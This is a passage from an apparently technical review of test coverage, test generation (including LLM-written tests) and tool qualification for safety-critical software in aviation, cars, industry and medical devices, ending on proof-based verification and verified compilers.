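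Checking every internal variable mostly solved this problem. With that oracle, the suites generated for the three ordinary coverage measures were at most 14.6% worse than random ones on the avionics systems. But somebody would have to specify the correct value of every variable at every step, which is usually too much work.

Observable MC/DC instead addresses the problem by requiring that each condition affect the outcome of its decision and that this effect reach something the oracle checks. In the example, `pressure_ok` would have to be true. With the output-only oracle, suites generated this way beat random ones on all seven systems. They are harder to generate, though, and on the docking and infusion pump systems the tool reached only 51% to 76% of the coverage goals.

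The infusion pump came with ten known faults from its development, seven in the manager and three in the alarms. The researchers generated tests from the faulty versions, as developers would before they knew about the faults. On the manager, only 1.8% of the tests generated for MC/DC failed, compared with 27.3% of the random tests. On the alarms, more than 90% of both kinds failed, mostly because one fault at start-up affected nearly every test.

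Most of these faults were omissions. The pump could start an infusion with an empty drug reservoir, and a patient could get a second dose straight away by stopping and restarting the pump. Gay and colleagues point out that coverage can't account for code that nobody wrote. This problem is more serious than it appears from the average scores, because many flight software failures come from bad requirements.

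**Restructured code.** Developers can make MC/DC easier to reach by splitting a complicated decision into simpler ones. For the interlock, they could write:

`request = L || M;`
`deploy = W && request;`

Suppose the programmer mistakenly types `L && M` in the first line, so that the pilot's lever no longer works on its own. The tests 010, 001, 011, 100 and 111 give full MC/DC on both the correct and faulty versions of these two lines, and all five pass. If the same mistake were in a single-line decision, any set of tests with full MC/DC would expose it.

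*The Effect of Program and Model Structure on the Effectiveness of MC/DC* (Gay, Rajan and colleagues, 2016) examines how splitting complex decisions into simpler ones affects MC/DC in four avionics systems. Tests that fully covered the split-up code reached only 13% to 68% MC/DC on equivalent code with the decisions combined. They also found 18% to 99% fewer faults in the combined code than tests generated from it. Developers can cause this without trying to game the metric, because short, simple decisions are also easier to read. The paper recommends measuring MC/DC on a version with the decisions combined, however the developers write the code.

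### Coverage as a check on other tests

Coverage worked better in the 2015 experiment when the researchers used it to select tests. They started with a large pool of random tests and kept small subsets with the same coverage. On the avionics systems, these subsets found up to 13.1% more faults than random suites of equal size, although the gain for MC/DC was at most 6.8%.

Choosing tests first and measuring coverage afterwards is also how DO-178C intends coverage to work. Engineers write tests from the requirements, then use coverage to find what those tests missed. Nellis and colleagues list what a gap can mean:

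- The requirements or the tests have left out a case.
- The program has a feature that nobody asked for, and the developer must remove it.
- A requirement is too vague to describe the behaviour fully.
- No input can reach the code, either because of a programming error or because it is a leftover from a code generator or a deliberate defence against hardware faults.

Each cause of a gap in code coverage needs a different response, but an automatically generated test can close the gap in the report without anyone finding out what caused it.

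In *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion*, Dupuy and Leveson (2000) followed the intended order on about 6,000 lines of C code that controlled the orientation of a scientific satellite, HETE-2. The first round of tests, which came from the specification and ran in a simulator, already found serious mistakes. One threshold was 1,000 times too large. In what would count as a robustness test, an impossible negative value for the time spent in a mode made the software move to the next mode too early.

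The coverage measurements then showed that most of the unexercised code dealt with errors, such as a failed magnetometer, corrupted sensor data or a clock that jumped backwards. Most of the extra tests passed, but the coverage work also exposed several errors:

- **Solar paddles.** An early version of the software stored the state of the four paddles as 0 or 1. A later version used one bit for each paddle, so "all deployed" became 15. Some code still checked for 1, so it used the wrong figures for how the satellite's mass was distributed. The effect was too small to notice in the simulations.
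- **Sun sensors.** If communication with one sensor failed, the software discarded the data from all of them. That made sense for a brief dropout but not for a sensor that had failed permanently.
- **Magnetometers.** An invalid magnetometer selection crashed the program.

This is good evidence that measuring coverage after requirements-based testing is worthwhile, but weaker evidence for MC/DC in particular. Only 11% of the decisions in the HETE-2 software had more than one condition, and for the rest MC/DC is the same as decision coverage. Finding one problem did require MC/DC, but Dupuy and Leveson say that problem would have caused no damage. Decision coverage would have been enough to find the paddle error.

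The coverage work took about 40% of the total testing time. The study covers one program and doesn't compare the coverage work with spending the same time on more specification-based tests, so it can't show that coverage was the best use of that time.

The satellite study and the 2015 experiment are compatible because they handled gaps in code coverage differently. On HETE-2, people examined each gap, worked out what the code was for, and decided what it should do. In the experiment, a tool only took the shortest route to each gap.

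Nellis and colleagues connected a coverage tool to a model checker that finds inputs to reach an unexercised piece of code or, in some cases, proves that none exist. This can save an engineer hours of puzzling over a branch. They automated every step of their process except deciding why the original tests missed that branch and what the correct result is, which the engineer still has to do.

### What generated tests have achieved in industry

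**Train control.** *A Comparative Study of Manual and Automated Testing for Industrial Control Software* (Enoiu, Čaušević et al., 2017) compares generated tests with those that engineers at Bombardier Transportation wrote for a real train. The engineers worked from specifications in ordinary language, while the generator worked from the code and aimed for decision coverage. The study used 61 programs and 5,161 mutants, again with the original program as the reference.

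| Average per program | Engineers' tests | Generated tests |
|---|---|---|
| Decision coverage | 96.3% | 97.5% |
| Mutants detected | 86.3% | 82.9% |
| Number of tests | 12.8 | 7.4 |

The difference in mutants detected is small enough to be due to chance. The engineers' tests were clearly better at detecting some kinds of fault, and on average detected 12% to 13% more of the mutants with a wrong logic operator, an inverted signal or the wrong type of timer. Even when made as long as the manual suites, the generated suites did not outperform them.

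The generated tests needed about 90% less time, according to a cost model based on how long three engineers took to test some of the programs. That estimate includes time for people to check the results. *An Industrial Study on Automated Test Generation and Manual Testing*, by the same researchers, explains that the tool supplies only inputs and an engineer adds the expected outputs from the specification. The researchers excluded 32 of the 114 programs in the original project, mainly because the model checker didn't support their data types.

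For these programs, a generator chose inputs nearly as well as experienced engineers, at a fraction of the cost. This is a better result than the avionics experiment would suggest. Train control programs are small, with an average of 18 branches and ten inputs, which probably helps.

Other generators need people to supply different information. Pairwise testing chooses inputs so that every pair of values occurs together in at least one test. In *Can Pairwise Testing Perform Comparably to Manually Handcrafted Testing* (2017), which used 45 Bombardier programs, a test engineer first had to specify each input's range and constraints. In 64% of the programs, the resulting tests were as good at finding faults as the engineers' own. Model-based testing derives tests from a model of how the system should behave. In *Evaluating System-Level Test Generation for Industrial Software*, Zafar, Afzal and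 Enoiu (2022) found that it gave higher MC/DC than either manual or combinatorial tests, which include pairwise tests. But in a later paper, *An Empirical Evaluation of System-Level Test Effectiveness for Safety-Critical Software*, they write that there is still little evidence of how well such tests find faults, especially for whole systems.

Some industrial studies measure only coverage. *SmartUnit* (2018) describes a tool that generated unit tests for aerospace, automotive and subway signalling software. A trained engineer writes tests for five to eight functions a day, so the savings on a large project could be considerable. But the paper compares generated and manual tests by coverage, so it doesn't show whether the generated tests would find as many faults.

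**Tests from formal requirements.** *Functional Requirements-Based Automated Testing for Avionics* (Sun, Brain and colleagues, 2017) solved the oracle problem more directly. The project used Rolls-Royce software written in Ada. Engineers first restated each requirement as a contract, which sets out what must be true before and after a function runs. One example is a function that adds two numbers but never returns more than 10. Its contract requires the result to equal the sum if the sum is 10 or less, and 10 otherwise.

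The generator used only the contract, not the function's code. It combined MC/DC with boundary values, so for this example it searched for inputs with sums below 10, exactly 10 and above 10. The contract also served as the oracle, so a test failed if the function violated it. These tests could expose wrong code because they were not based on that code.

The researchers tried this on a health monitor and a temperature sensor component. The tests reached every statement in ten of the eleven functions and 68.75% of the statements in the other. They traced gaps like this partly to contracts that needed refining and partly to how their tool translated contracts. They did not report how many faults the tests found.

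Automating low-level tests could save a lot of work. Sun and colleagues estimate that writing, debugging and reviewing them by hand takes two days per function. A project with 250,000 lines of code has about 10,000 functions, so its tests would take 20,000 working days. Sun and colleagues put the total at 50 person-years, but it is closer to 90.

People still have to write the contracts, and any mistake or omission in them carries over into the tests. Even with a perfect contract, a generator could choose the same four tests that missed the fault in `(W && L) || M`, because those tests also give full MC/DC on the requirement itself. For three switches, it would be safer to run all eight combinations.

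**Tests written by LLMs.** An LLM can work from requirements in ordinary language, so nobody has to write a contract first. *EmbC-Test* (Harnot, Komarnicki et al., 2026) describes a system in use at Hydac Software, which develops embedded control software. For each requirement, the system searches the company's files for relevant source code and old tests, then gives these and the requirement to an LLM, which writes a complete test including the expected result.

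All the generated tests were valid code, and 84.5% passed when they ran, compared with 50.5% when the LLM got no material from the company's files. Two experts reviewed the output of the best configuration. They accepted 38.9% of the tests as they were, wanted changes to 55.6% and rejected the rest. Branch coverage reached 43%, well below the 76% of the company's manual tests, but engineers had refined those over months and the LLM had one attempt.

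The researchers estimate that testing 57 requirements would take 19 hours instead of 57, a saving of 66%. Most of the remaining time goes on correcting tests, and it should fall as models improve.

The pass rate is harder to interpret. A generated test can fail because the test is wrong or because it has found a bug, and a high pass rate can mean that the tests are good or that they only repeat what the code already does. The LLM is given the existing source code as well as the requirement, so its expected results aren't independent of the program. Harnot and colleagues did not seed faults to find out how many the tests would catch. For now, the evidence that the expected results are right comes from the judgment of the engineers who review them.

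Engineers also test safety functions through fault injection, which means deliberately causing a fault, such as making a sensor report the wrong speed. In *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection*, Abboush, Hatahet and Rausch (2025) used LLMs to plan such tests for a car. Under one requirement, the car must keep at least five metres from the vehicle ahead if the speed data are uncertain. The LLM has to infer from this that the test should disturb the speed sensor.

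The best model, GPT-4o from 2024, scored 97.5% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed sensors and wrong ones. The task was fairly easy, since the model only had to pick one or two sensors from a list of five. The researchers defined the types of fault in advance, and a test engineer chose when each fault should occur.

To judge the outcome, Abboush and colleagues first recorded a "golden run", in which the car's control unit drove a simulated vehicle with no faults. They then repeated the drive with the fault and compared the two. The comparison shows what the fault changed, but many changes are harmless or even desirable, such as slowing down when the speed sensor becomes unreliable. Safety depends on the five metres in the requirement, and in this study the test engineers judged whether the car behaved safely.

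## When a tool's output can be used without checking it

In the industrial trials of test generators, people still supplied or reviewed the expected results. That work takes much of the time that automation was supposed to save, so companies would like to skip it. Safety standards allow this if the developer qualifies the tool, which means producing separate evidence that it is reliable enough for that use. The rule is much the same in every sector and applies when a tool replaces or reduces a required activity and nobody verifies its output.

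Checking a tool's output often costs less than qualifying the tool. A compiler could introduce any kind of error into flight software, yet aircraft projects usually don't qualify their compilers, because they test the compiled program anyway. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020) gives this example in reply to drone makers who had complained that qualification kept them from using helpful tools. The forum is a user group of the standards bodies RTCA and EUROCAE, and its papers are informational, not official guidance.

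### Inserting an error and missing one

How much evidence a tool needs depends partly on the harm it could do. A code generator that writes "or" where the design has "and" puts a fault into the aircraft's software. A coverage analyser that reports 100% when the true figure is 90% can't add a fault, but it can hide a gap in the tests. That gap matters only if the software also contains a fault that the missing tests would have found, so aviation standards require much less evidence for tools that can only miss errors.

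Even a tool that can insert errors is usually harmless when it fails. According to *Dissimilar tools* (Pothon, 2015), a code generator may crash and produce nothing, produce code that the compiler rejects, get only the comments and headers wrong, or create data that the program never uses. None of these failures affects safety. The dangerous case is code that compiles, does something other than what the design specifies, and gets past every later check.

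### Aviation's three criteria

DO-178C sorts tools by three criteria, which LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications*, a briefing from a company that sells test tools, sets out as follows:

- **Criterion 1:** the tool's output becomes part of the airborne software, so the tool could insert an error.
- **Criterion 2:** the tool automates a verification activity and could miss an error, and the developer also uses its output to justify dropping or reducing some other activity.
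- **Criterion 3:** the tool could miss an error, but the developer claims credit only for the activity it automates.

Criteria 2 and 3 are easy to confuse. Suppose an analysis tool proves that a program never divides by zero. If the developer uses the tool instead of reviewing the code for such divisions, criterion 3 applies. If the developer also drops the robustness tests that use zero as an input, criterion 2 applies, because neither the review nor those tests would be there to catch a division the tool missed.

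The criterion and the software level together give a tool qualification level, or TQL. TQL-1 is the most demanding.

| Tool | Level A software | Level B software | Level C software | Level D software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1 (could insert an error) | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2 (could miss an error, and replaces other work too) | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3 (could miss an error) | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

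A companion standard, DO-330, lists what each level requires. TQL-1, the strictest, has 76 objectives and covers tools such as a generator that writes Level A code from diagrams, if nobody reviews the code against the diagrams. TQL-5, the least strict, has 14. The Forum for Aeronautical Software describes it as a "full black box approach", meaning that the developer needs evidence that the tool does its job, but not of how it was built. Most tools are TQL-5, and the forum thinks DO-330 looks more daunting than it is.

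To qualify a test runner, an engineer might write an operational requirement that it must report a failure whenever the measured output differs from the expected one. The engineer would then feed it deliberately wrong results, such as an open reverser that should be shut, a missing value, or a rig that stops responding halfway through. If the runner flags them all, the engineer records the version, settings and operating system, and the team uses exactly that setup. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a tool that searches programs for errors, lists similar items for qualifying that tool: operational requirements that state what it can and can't cover, a verification plan, a process for handling anomalies, and controls that keep developers on the qualified version.

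An aviation authority accepts the tool for one project at a time. Vendors sell packs with ready-made requirements, test cases and expected results, but developers still have to show that the tool works in their own environment. According to LDRA, an approval from a testing body such as TÜV is irrelevant to a project that uses DO-330.

### Cars and industrial plant

Under ISO 26262, each use of a tool gets two ratings. Tool impact is TI1 if there is a good argument that no malfunction of the tool could introduce an error into the safety-related product or let one go undetected, and TI2 otherwise. Tool error detection is TD1 if the carmaker has high confidence that other steps would prevent or catch a malfunction, TD2 if the confidence is medium, and TD3 otherwise.

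The two ratings give a tool confidence level, or TCL.

| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **TI1** | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| **TI2** | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

TCL1 requires no qualification and TCL3 requires the most, the reverse of aviation's numbering. At TCL2 and TCL3, the standard gives the carmaker four methods: cite a record of successful use, assess how the vendor developed the tool, test the tool, or use one that the vendor developed to a safety standard. It recommends the last two more strongly for TCL2 at ASIL D and for TCL3 at ASIL C and D.

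Tools that could insert an error and tools that could miss one are both rated TI2, so this distinction, which is very important in aviation, doesn't directly affect the tool confidence level (TCL). The level depends almost entirely on whether a later step in the process would catch the mistake. A carmaker can therefore lower a tool from TCL3 to TCL1 by adding a good review after it, without changing the tool.

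IEC 61508 instead classifies tools used in development by what they do. The rail standard uses the same three classes.

| Class | What the tool can do | Examples | What the developer must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Nothing that contributes to the running code | Text editor, requirements tool without code generation | Nothing specific to the tool |
| T2 | Fail to reveal a defect, but not create one | Test harness, coverage analyser, static analyser | Clear documentation of its behaviour, and an assessment of how far the project relies on it and how it could fail |
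| T3 | Contribute to the running code, directly or indirectly | Compiler, code generator | The same, plus evidence that the tool conforms to its documentation |

The evidence for a T3 tool combines a history of successful use with tests of the tool. Without this evidence, the developer must control the failures that faults in the tool could cause, for example by checking the tool's output. A human check therefore changes how much the project depends on the tool, but not the tool's class.

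Requirements for compilers differ by industry, which explains some contradictory advice. A compiler is a T3 tool when used for a factory controller, may be anything from TCL1 to TCL3 for a car, and usually needs no qualification for an aircraft. *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) is therefore too broad when it describes qualification by a regulatory body as something every compiler for safety-critical code should have.

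### Medical devices

Medical rules have no equivalent of the TQL table. The general requirement comes from ISO 13485, the quality management standard. Manufacturers must validate software they use in the quality system, in production, or in monitoring and measurement, with effort proportionate to the risk. US regulations have incorporated the standard since 2 February 2026.

The following day, the US regulator reissued its advice on how to comply. The FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026) asks manufacturers to decide separately for each feature of a program whether its failure could foreseeably compromise the device's safety. If so, the feature has a "high process risk" and needs evidence in proportion to the possible harm to patients. One listed sign of high risk is software that determines whether a product is acceptable "with limited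 or no additional human awareness or review".

Two examples in the guidance differ only in whether a person checks the materials. In the first, software orders materials and delivers them to the production line, and a qualified person checks them before use. A mix-up would be a nuisance, but that person should reject the wrong materials, so the risk isn't high. In the second, the software also does the checking, so the same mistake could end up in a device, and the manufacturer must treat the feature as high-risk.

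Another example, from test automation, is a tool that records what users click on in a production system and turns this into test scripts for later versions. The FDA rates it low-risk because it runs in a separate test environment, where a failure would only delay updates. That rating seems a little generous, because a script that missed a real fault could let a bad update into production. In aviation, that possibility would be a reason to qualify the tool.

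The guidance also applies to AI tools and has no special rules for them. But it is not binding, and it doesn't cover how manufacturers verify a device's own software. The maker of an infusion pump can therefore use its reasoning for a tool that tests the pump's firmware, but can't cite it as the applicable rule. Craven (2025) reported in *FDA finalizes device production and quality system software guidance* that the agency had left unanswered some of the industry's concerns about validating particular kinds of tools in the previous edition.

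### Four tools for the interlock

The thrust reverser interlock is Level A software, so any tool that inserts unchecked code into it would need to be qualified to TQL-1. The tools that test it need much less rigorous qualification.

The test runner sets the inputs on the rig, compares the reverser command with the expected value and records a pass or a failure. Its worst error would be to record a pass for a test in which the reverser opened in flight. It can miss an error but can't insert one, so criterion 3 applies and the level is TQL-5. The runner wouldn't need to be qualified if an engineer compared every measured value with the expected one. Checking only the recorded passes wouldn't be enough, because the runner produced them.

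A **coverage analyser** is also a criterion 3 tool at TQL-5. It inserts markers only into a test copy of the code. The developer has to show that the markers don't change the results, for example by running the same tests on the unmarked program. If the marked copy were used in flight, criterion 1 would apply.

A test generator needs no qualification if a competent person verifies its tests. The Forum for Aeronautical Software adds that this check must confirm the whole activity the tool has taken over. If the generator produces the four tests that gave full MC/DC on the faulty interlock, each with the correct expected result, a reviewer who looks only for wrong tests will approve them all. The reviewer must also look for missing tests, such as one with the maintenance switch on in flight.

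If no one reviews the tests, the developer relies on the generator's output, and the same generator needs at least TQL-5. It may need TQL-4, because DO-178C treats writing tests and verifying them as separate activities, and a tool that automates only the writing falls under criterion 2 if the developer uses it to skip the verification. The developer could argue that the tool automates both, which would keep it at criterion 3. The authority decides, and the developer would be wise to ask at the planning stage.

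| Tool | DO-178C, Level A | ISO 26262 | IEC 61508 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test runner, results not rechecked | TQL-5 | TCL2 or TCL3 | T2 |
| Coverage analyser, figures not rechecked | TQL-5 | TCL2 or TCL3 | T2 |
| Test generator, tests reviewed | No qualification | TCL1 | T2 |
| Test generator, tests not reviewed | TQL-5 or TQL-4 | TCL2 or TCL3 | T2 |

The last two rows describe the same program. Only what people do with its output has changed.

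Even without a review, engineers would find some of a test generator's mistakes, because they would investigate when a wrong expected result made a test fail on correct code. They would not notice missing tests or expected results copied from faulty code, so a generator that reads the code is less suitable for unreviewed use than one that reads only the requirement.

### Using one tool to check another

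Another program can check a tool's output. Pothon describes an arrangement in which an unqualified generator writes the flight code, a second generator writes its own version from the same design, and a comparison program looks for differences. The developer qualifies the second generator and the comparison program together. Because that pair can miss errors but can't add them to the flight code, it needs TQL-5 at every software level, whereas the first generator would need TQL-1 for Level A on its own. Wagner, Cofer and colleagues (2017), in *Formal Methods Tool Qualification*, explored a similar approach of qualifying a small program that checks proofs instead of the large one that produces them.

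The developer gets less certification credit with this arrangement than with a qualified generator. Checking the output satisfies some of the objectives for reviewing source code, but the developer still has to do all the testing, whereas qualifying a generator involves tests that can replace some of the project's own. A comparison program may also be unable to determine how long the code takes to run or how much memory it needs.

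The two generators must also be unlikely to make the same mistake. Pothon would not accept tools that share code libraries, and doubts that two tools sharing a scripting language would be acceptable, because a fault in the interpreter could affect both. These are Pothon's own views. The Forum for Aeronautical Software discussed the subject but did not reach a consensus.

*Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) tested automatic checking of AI output in a structural analysis of a wing spar. An AI model wrote the program that defined the spar's geometry. The geometry had to pass 23 fixed checks before the analysis could use it, and it passed them all on the first attempt. Established engineering software then calculated the stresses. Some were comfortably low, but a prescribed check on the calculation's accuracy hadn't produced enough evidence, so the workflow sent the stress criteria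 to an engineer instead of passing them. This was a single demonstration by Tan, who developed the framework, and the paper makes no claim about certification.

Such checks have the same weakness as tests generated from contracts. Tan points out that a checker can match the formal version of a requirement perfectly even when that version leaves out part of the requirement's intended meaning.

### Whether an LLM can qualify

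The same rule covers an LLM that writes tests or code. The developer has to qualify it unless somebody verifies everything it produces. Qualification involves, among other things, fixed operational requirements, repeatable output, known ways of failing, and a stable version, all of which are difficult for an LLM.

In *AI-Based Tooling* (2026), Charrier, an engineer at the embedded operating system maker Wind River, summarizes the usual objections to using AI output unchecked. The output is probabilistic, so it doesn't fit a process built around predictable tools. It is hard to estimate how often the tool raises false alarms or misses real problems. There are also doubts about how the vendor trained the model and whether anyone can explain its decisions. Charrier concludes that people must stay in the loop until the qualification standard changes.

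Some of the objections are stronger than others. At TQL-5, a developer doesn't have to show how a tool was built, so questions about training and explanation matter less than for a tool that writes flight code. The complaint about probabilistic output conflates randomness with unknown errors, which have different remedies.

An LLM normally picks each piece of its text partly at random from the likely candidates, so the same request can produce different tests on different runs. This is an obstacle to qualification. DO-178B, the older aviation standard, allowed developers to qualify only deterministic tools, which give the same output for the same input in the same environment. The FAA's *AC 20-115D* still lets established developers use their DO-178B processes on some new projects.

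This variation can also mostly be fixed. The developer can set the random seed so that the random choices are the same each time, or configure the model to always pick the most likely next piece of text. Output from hosted services may still vary slightly, because rounding can depend on what else the computer is processing, but a company that runs the model on its own hardware can control that too.

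A tool's randomness doesn't matter if something reliable checks its output. Random test generators have been useful for decades. Tan likewise argues that knowing whether an AI generator is deterministic isn't enough to decide whether its output is acceptable.

With a fixed seed, an LLM gives the same answer to the same question, even if that answer is wrong. Suppose it misreads the thrust reverser's interlock requirement and treats the maintenance switch as an override that works at any time. Every night, it will write a test that expects the reverser to deploy in the air when the switch is on. If a programmer has misread the requirement in the same way, the code will pass that test and the error will go unnoticed.

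Errors of this kind can be common and hard to see. *Is Vibe Coding the Future?* (2026) tested construction-site safety tools that LLMs had written at the request of simulated non-programmers. Of the scripts that ran without an error message, 45.3% broke US workplace safety rules. The requests were unconstrained and came from another industry, so the figure is a poor guide to how often an LLM would get an interlock test wrong. But it does show that running without an error message is poor evidence of correctness, as compiling was in Zhao and colleagues' microcontroller tests.

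A developer could try to measure the tool's error rate, using the same arithmetic as for failure-free flight hours. If n generated tests are all correct, the developer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. Showing a rate below one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 tests without a mistake, and someone has to check each one by another method. If the true rate were just under that limit, a project with 10,000 generated tests would contain about ten wrong ones on average.

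That amount of work is feasible, and a company could spread it over several projects, but the result holds only for requests like those in the sample, made to the same model with the same instructions. An ordinary test runner compares values with the same few lines of code in every test, so a modest number of well-chosen tests is good evidence of how it will handle the rest. Testing an LLM doesn't give that assurance, because it can handle 3,000 requirements correctly and get the next one wrong over an unusual phrase.

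According to DO-178C, as quoted by LDRA, the purpose of tool qualification is to give at least as much confidence as the process the tool replaces. Generated tests replace a process in which one person writes a test and another reviews it. How often those two people let a wrong expected result through is mostly unknown, so an LLM might already do better on some kinds of requirement. A company that wanted to argue this would first have to measure how often its own engineers miss such errors.

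Using a second LLM to check the first helps less than it seems to. Tan cites a comparison by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models, which found that their errors were substantially correlated. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. By Pothon's standard for dissimilar tools, this correlation should worry an assessor far more than a shared scripting language. Agreement between two models may still help in deciding which tests a person should look at first.

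A tool's operational requirements have to be specific enough to verify. "For a requirement with up to four on/off inputs, list every combination and the correct result" is specific enough that an engineer could test an LLM against it thoroughly, while "Write good tests for any requirement" is too vague. But once somebody had written the requirement being tested as a logical expression, a short conventional program could do the same job and would be much easier to qualify.

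The same problem arises if a tool checks the LLM's tests for the interlock. A small checker could evaluate `W && (L || M)` for all eight combinations and reject any set of tests with a missing row or a wrong result, which would catch the mistake about the maintenance switch. But the checker would then already contain the complete set of tests, so there would be no need for the LLM to write the expected results. The LLM is more useful where requirements are in imprecise English or the set-up code for the rig is tedious to write, but its output is also harder to check in those cases.

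The last difficulty is that models change quickly. Under IEC 61508, each new version of a tool needs qualification, although the developer can reuse earlier evidence if the changes are unlikely to have introduced serious new faults. The vendor of an ordinary tool can list what changed, but retraining a model might change any of its answers. *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* describes requalification as lengthy and expensive, and *ESBMC* reports the same conflict between requalification and frequent new features in a conventional research tool. A company that runs a model itself can freeze it to avoid unexpected changes and store it for later audits, but it then gives up the improvements in newer models.

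Qualification is still possible in principle. A frozen model with a narrow task, a fixed seed and a large body of checked results might reach TQL-5, but for most uses, checking the output currently looks much easier. Charrier's conclusion is right in practice for tasks that need judgment, but it is stricter than the rule, which allows a qualified checking tool to replace the person wherever the requirement is precise enough.

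### What authorities have said about AI tools

European regulators now explicitly apply the ordinary rule to AI. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) wrote that AI tools whose outputs are "fully and independently verified may not require qualification". If an organisation relies on an output in a safety-related activity without that verification, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

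This helps companies that want to use LLMs, because it means a tool isn't unacceptable just because it uses AI. But the word "may" leaves room for exceptions, and "fully" excludes spot checks. EASA also presented the paper as a contribution to international discussion, so a developer can't rely on it as it could on an accepted means of compliance.

EASA still lists its more detailed guidance on AI as a proposal. The agency published Proposed Issue 03 of its AI Concept Paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. According to the agency's announcement, EASA (2026), the new issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the paper's opening chapters, reports that LLMs are in scope and that off-the-shelf models would face strict limits on how critical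 their functions could be. Both descriptions are about AI that helps to fly aircraft or manage air traffic, not AI that helps engineers write and test conventional software.

The draft standard ISO/IEC 22440, on functional safety and AI, is more directly relevant. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body's project page, says that Part 1 will cover the use of AI "to design, develop and verify safety-related functions", as well as AI inside those functions. Slides from a June 2026 workshop, ELISA's *AI-based Tooling*, list an Appendix C on classifying and qualifying AI tools. ELISA is a project that promotes Linux in safety-critical systems. The comment period for the committee draft of Part 3, which gives examples, closed on 11 April 2026, according to the project record for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. The appendix could eventually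 give industrial companies and their assessors a common method for AI tools, but a draft can change, so for now they have to base their arguments on the existing tool classes.

ED-324 (called ARP6983 by its American co-publisher), the aviation standard people most often mention in this connection, won't settle when a tool's output can be used without checking it. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* describes it as a standard for developing and certifying AI "embedded into aerial vehicle and ground equipment", so it concerns AI in the product. Tan still described it as a draft in October 2026, and ELISA gave the end of the year as the planned publication date. After it is published, a developer who uses an LLM to test an ordinary interlock will still work from DO-178C and DO-330.

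## Automation that regulators have accepted

Assessors in aviation and nuclear power have accepted code that a program wrote, functions that nobody unit-tested and a compiler that comes with a mathematical proof. Each time, the manufacturer removed a human task and supplied other evidence against the same mistakes. People who work with safety standards often complain that certification relies on manual work and neglects better tools, and Ferreira and colleagues record the complaint that techniques such as theorem proving and static analysis are "only slowly adopted, if at all". These cases show that "if at all" is wrong, though "slowly" may be fair.

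Most accounts of the main cases below come from the companies involved, so they show that authorities can accept automation but not how often authorities have refused similar proposals.

| Case | Human task it removed | Evidence in its place | What people still did |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCADE KCG, a code generator for aircraft software | Writing code and reviewing it against the design | Qualification of the generator at the strictest level | Drew and reviewed the design, tested on the target computer |
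| Unit proof at Airbus | Writing and running unit tests for some functions | Proofs that the code meets its contracts | Wrote the contracts, finished hard proofs, tested the whole system |
| CompCert, a compiler used at MTU for a nuclear application | Some of the checking of compiled code | A machine-checked proof about the compiler, plus a qualification case | Wrote the C code and tested the controller |
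| TELEPERM XS, a nuclear control platform | Writing code and comparing it with the diagrams | A separate program that checks every translation | Drew the diagrams, validated the final system |
| RT-Tester, a test generator for aircraft, cars and trains | Choosing inputs and programming tests | A replay of each test log against a model | Built the model, chose realistic scenarios |

### Code generated from diagrams

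In SCADE, engineers draw control software as block diagrams and state machines, and the KCG code generator turns the drawing into C. The resulting software runs in cycles. Each cycle reads the inputs, does the internal processing and then updates the outputs (Peleska, 2013, *Industrial-Strength Model-Based Testing*). For the thrust reverser interlock, an engineer would connect the lever and the maintenance switch to an "or" block, then connect that block and the wheel sensor to an "and" block. KCG would then generate the line of C that a programmer would otherwise write by hand.

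Aircraft projects have qualified KCG for Level A software, which lets developers skip some low-level testing and the review of the generated code against the diagram. Qualifying a generator to the strictest level takes a lot of work, but its maker can reuse most of that work for every customer, and the restricted design language is simpler to translate than a general programming language.

The people who used to review code now have to review diagrams. If an engineer draws `(W && L) || M` by mistake, KCG will faithfully translate it into code. Simulating the diagram helps to find such mistakes, but it earns limited certification credit. Peleska's later *Model-based Avionic Systems Testing for the Airbus Family* (2018) explains that aviation's supplement on model-based development doesn't let simulation replace tests of the real system for low-level requirements, robustness or compatibility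 with the hardware.

### Proof instead of unit tests

A unit test runs one function on a few chosen inputs. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs (about 18 billion billion), which is too many to test, but a proof can cover them all.

*Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy, Ledinot and colleagues, 2013) describes how Airbus used proofs in place of unit tests for some of its software. Engineers write each low-level requirement as a contract, like those in the Rolls-Royce test generation project. For the interlock, the contract would require `deploy` to be true exactly when `W && (L || M)` is true. A tool works backwards through the code to find the condition that must hold before the function runs for the contract to hold afterwards. A theorem prover then tries to show that this condition is always met.

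The proof fails on the faulty version, `(W && L) || M`, because the code violates the contract when the aircraft is in the air with the maintenance switch on. Four tests that achieved full MC/DC missed that fault. When the prover can't complete a proof of correct code, an engineer has to help it or go back to testing.

Airbus began using proofs under DO-178B, before aviation had detailed rules for them. Those rules came in 2011 with DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C. Since a proof doesn't execute the code, there is no coverage to measure. DO-333 instead requires the developer to show that the proofs cover each requirement fully, that the set of requirements is complete, and that the code has no unintended data flows or superfluous parts. Completeness is the hardest to show, because no tool can prove that no requirement is missing.

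Moy and colleagues also describe how Dassault applied proof to robustness, aiming to show that abnormal inputs can't cause problems such as a number growing too large for its storage.

Peleska notes that under DO-333, even comprehensive use of formal methods can't replace testing that the executable code is compatible with the target computer.

### A compiler that comes with a proof

A proof about C code is worth little if the compiler translates the code wrongly. According to *A formally verified compiler back-end* (2009), makers of safety-critical software dealt with this by testing more, turning off compiler optimisations and, in extreme cases, reviewing the generated assembly code by hand. At Level A, a developer must also cover any machine code that can't be traced to the source, such as a branch the compiler added.

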